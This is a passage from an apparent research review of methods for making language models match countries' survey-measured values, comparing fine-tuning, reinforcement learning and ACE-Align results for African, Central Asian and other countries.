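| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.859 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.820 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.626 | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 0.231, but about three-quarters of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer these questions, including how much they disagree.

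Before training, naming the correct African country instead of a random one made almost no difference for the first three models. After training, it added between 0.030 and 0.049, although the training included no African survey results. The models must already have had some information about these countries, even if only about which other countries they resemble, and the training led them to use it. This result is more consistent with models failing to use information they have than with models simply lacking it.

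Leaving questions out of training lowered scores much more than leaving out countries, which made little difference. On 61 political questions left out of training, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.783 for the African countries, which were also left out, and 0.777 for the 46 countries it had trained on. The Wasserstein distance was slightly worse for the African countries (0.080 against 0.073). The African score of 0.783 was well below the 0.881 on the training questions. The share of questions on which the Llama models picked the most common answer also fell sharply on the new questions, especially for Egypt and Tunisia.

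Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and several Middle Eastern countries were among the 46 countries. Both Llama models improved on the political questions for every country in that group, but nobody has tested what happens when Central Asia is left out. After fine-tuning, the models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do.

A simpler method is to give every African country the average answers of the 46 training countries. Cao and colleagues report that this scores only 0.509 on the 150 questions. That is hard to believe, because a fine-tuned model scores above 0.82 even when told the wrong country, so it remains unclear how much fine-tuning improves on averaging.

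Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, has produced large gains for Iraq. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the majority answers to 62 WVS questions into statements of each country's values. A second model then rewarded answers that agreed with a statement and penalised those that contradicted one. Training a small Qwen model separately for each of nine countries raised its score by 15.6 points for Iraq (from 70.8 to 86.4 out of 100), 8.5 for Turkey and 2.3 for the United States. Putting survey examples in the prompt raised the score for Iraq by only 4.6 points. The value statements came from the same survey used for scoring, which favours the method, but the answers for Iraq also moved closer to its scores on the separate Hofstede questionnaire. None of the nine countries was in Africa or Central Asia.

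### Correcting one country can harm another

Training on a single country can simply move the error elsewhere. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested three models from different countries on one question, the importance of God. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 personas defined by country, sex, age and education. Poland wasn't in the seventh wave, so Slovakia stood in for it. The table gives the average normalised Wasserstein distance:

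| Model and origin | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model matched its own country of origin best. But Americans disagree widely about God, while 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, so China is easier to match for a model that gives similar answers every time. Comparing models on the same country is fairer. The Polish model then does best on Slovaks, but also on everyone else, and the Chinese model still does much worse than the others on Chinese people, so a model's origin clearly doesn't guarantee a good match.

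Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on the five personas it matched worst, all of them American, using their answers to non-religious questions. The error for these five fell by 16.8% on average. It also fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, but it rose by 50.2% for Chinese personas, and older Chinese people became the five worst matches. The training had pushed answers upwards for everyone. Fine-tuning Qwen in the same way failed, as its error rose by 13.9% on the five Chinese personas used to train it.

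The study covers no African, Central Asian or Middle Eastern country, and one question is a narrow basis for conclusions. The results still suggest that training on 46 countries worked better because a model trained only on American responses can reduce its loss by shifting all its answers, whereas a model trained on many countries has to learn how they differ.

### Egypt gains most and Ethiopia least

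Luo and colleagues' method, ACE-Align, trains a model on differences between groups within a country. The model first learns the most common answer in each group (for example, married rural women without a degree). It then learns how answers change when one trait changes, for instance from rural to urban. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on WVS data held back from training, using personas that specify a country and two other traits. The last two columns give results for other ways of training on the same survey.

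| Country | Before training | ACE-Align | Method of Cao and colleagues | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 72.9 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Ethiopia | 74.1 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Nigeria | 77.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

With ACE-Align, Egypt gained 12.3 points, the most of all 14 countries, and Ethiopia gained 5.1, the least. Nigeria gained 7.8, below the average of 9.0 for the 11 countries outside Africa. The study included no Central Asian country.

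A lack of data doesn't explain Ethiopia's small gain from ACE-Align. Its survey had 1,230 respondents, about as many as Egypt's and Nigeria's, and both of the other methods did better there. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards answers that the model gives less often than people do, and the method of Cao and colleagues also trains on the whole distribution of answers. ACE-Align's first step uses only the most common answer, and when Luo and colleagues trained with that step alone, Ethiopia's score fell to 72.9. With a much larger Llama model, Ethiopia gained more from ACE-Align than Egypt did, so the weak result may be specific to the smaller model.

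### A country with a survey and a country without one

Every model in the ACE-Align comparison was trained on survey answers from the country it was tested on. The seventh wave has 1,276 respondents from Kazakhstan but none from neighbouring Turkmenistan, so it provides no answers for training a model on Turkmenistan in the same way.

| Step | Kazakhstan | Turkmenistan |
|---|---|---|
| Survey examples in the prompt | Use Kazakh majority answers | Borrow another country's answers |
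| Value personas | Sample Kazakh respondents | Borrow another country's respondents |
| Fine-tuning on distributions | Include Kazakh answers | Train on other countries, then name Turkmenistan |
| ACE-Align | Compare groups of at least ten Kazakhs | Not possible |
| Checking the result | Compare with answers held back from training | Not possible with the WVS |

Using one country's opinions to stand in for another's is risky even between neighbours. If a model reproduced Kazakh opinion perfectly and presented it as Turkmen opinion, its error would equal the difference between the two countries, which the WVS has never measured. Neighbours can differ a lot, as Jordan and Iraq do on homosexuality.

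Fine-tuning on other countries looks more promising for Turkmenistan, given how well it worked for the eight African countries that Cao and colleagues left out of training. Researchers could fine-tune a model on survey data from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan and then have it answer for Turkmenistan. But Cao and colleagues could confirm their result only because the African countries had survey data to check it against.

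Even with survey data, Egypt, Tajikistan and the other countries missing from the cultural map would have incomplete value personas, though a persona with nine sentences might work nearly as well as one with ten. Abels and colleagues found that every question helped on average, but some made the match worse for particular countries.

The errors of value personas fell quickly as Abels and colleagues added the first few people, then levelled off, so a new survey might bring much of the benefit by asking a fairly small but representative sample ten questions. For much of Africa, Afrobarometer's surveys already provide data for fine-tuning, and they cover the political subjects on which models most need improvement.
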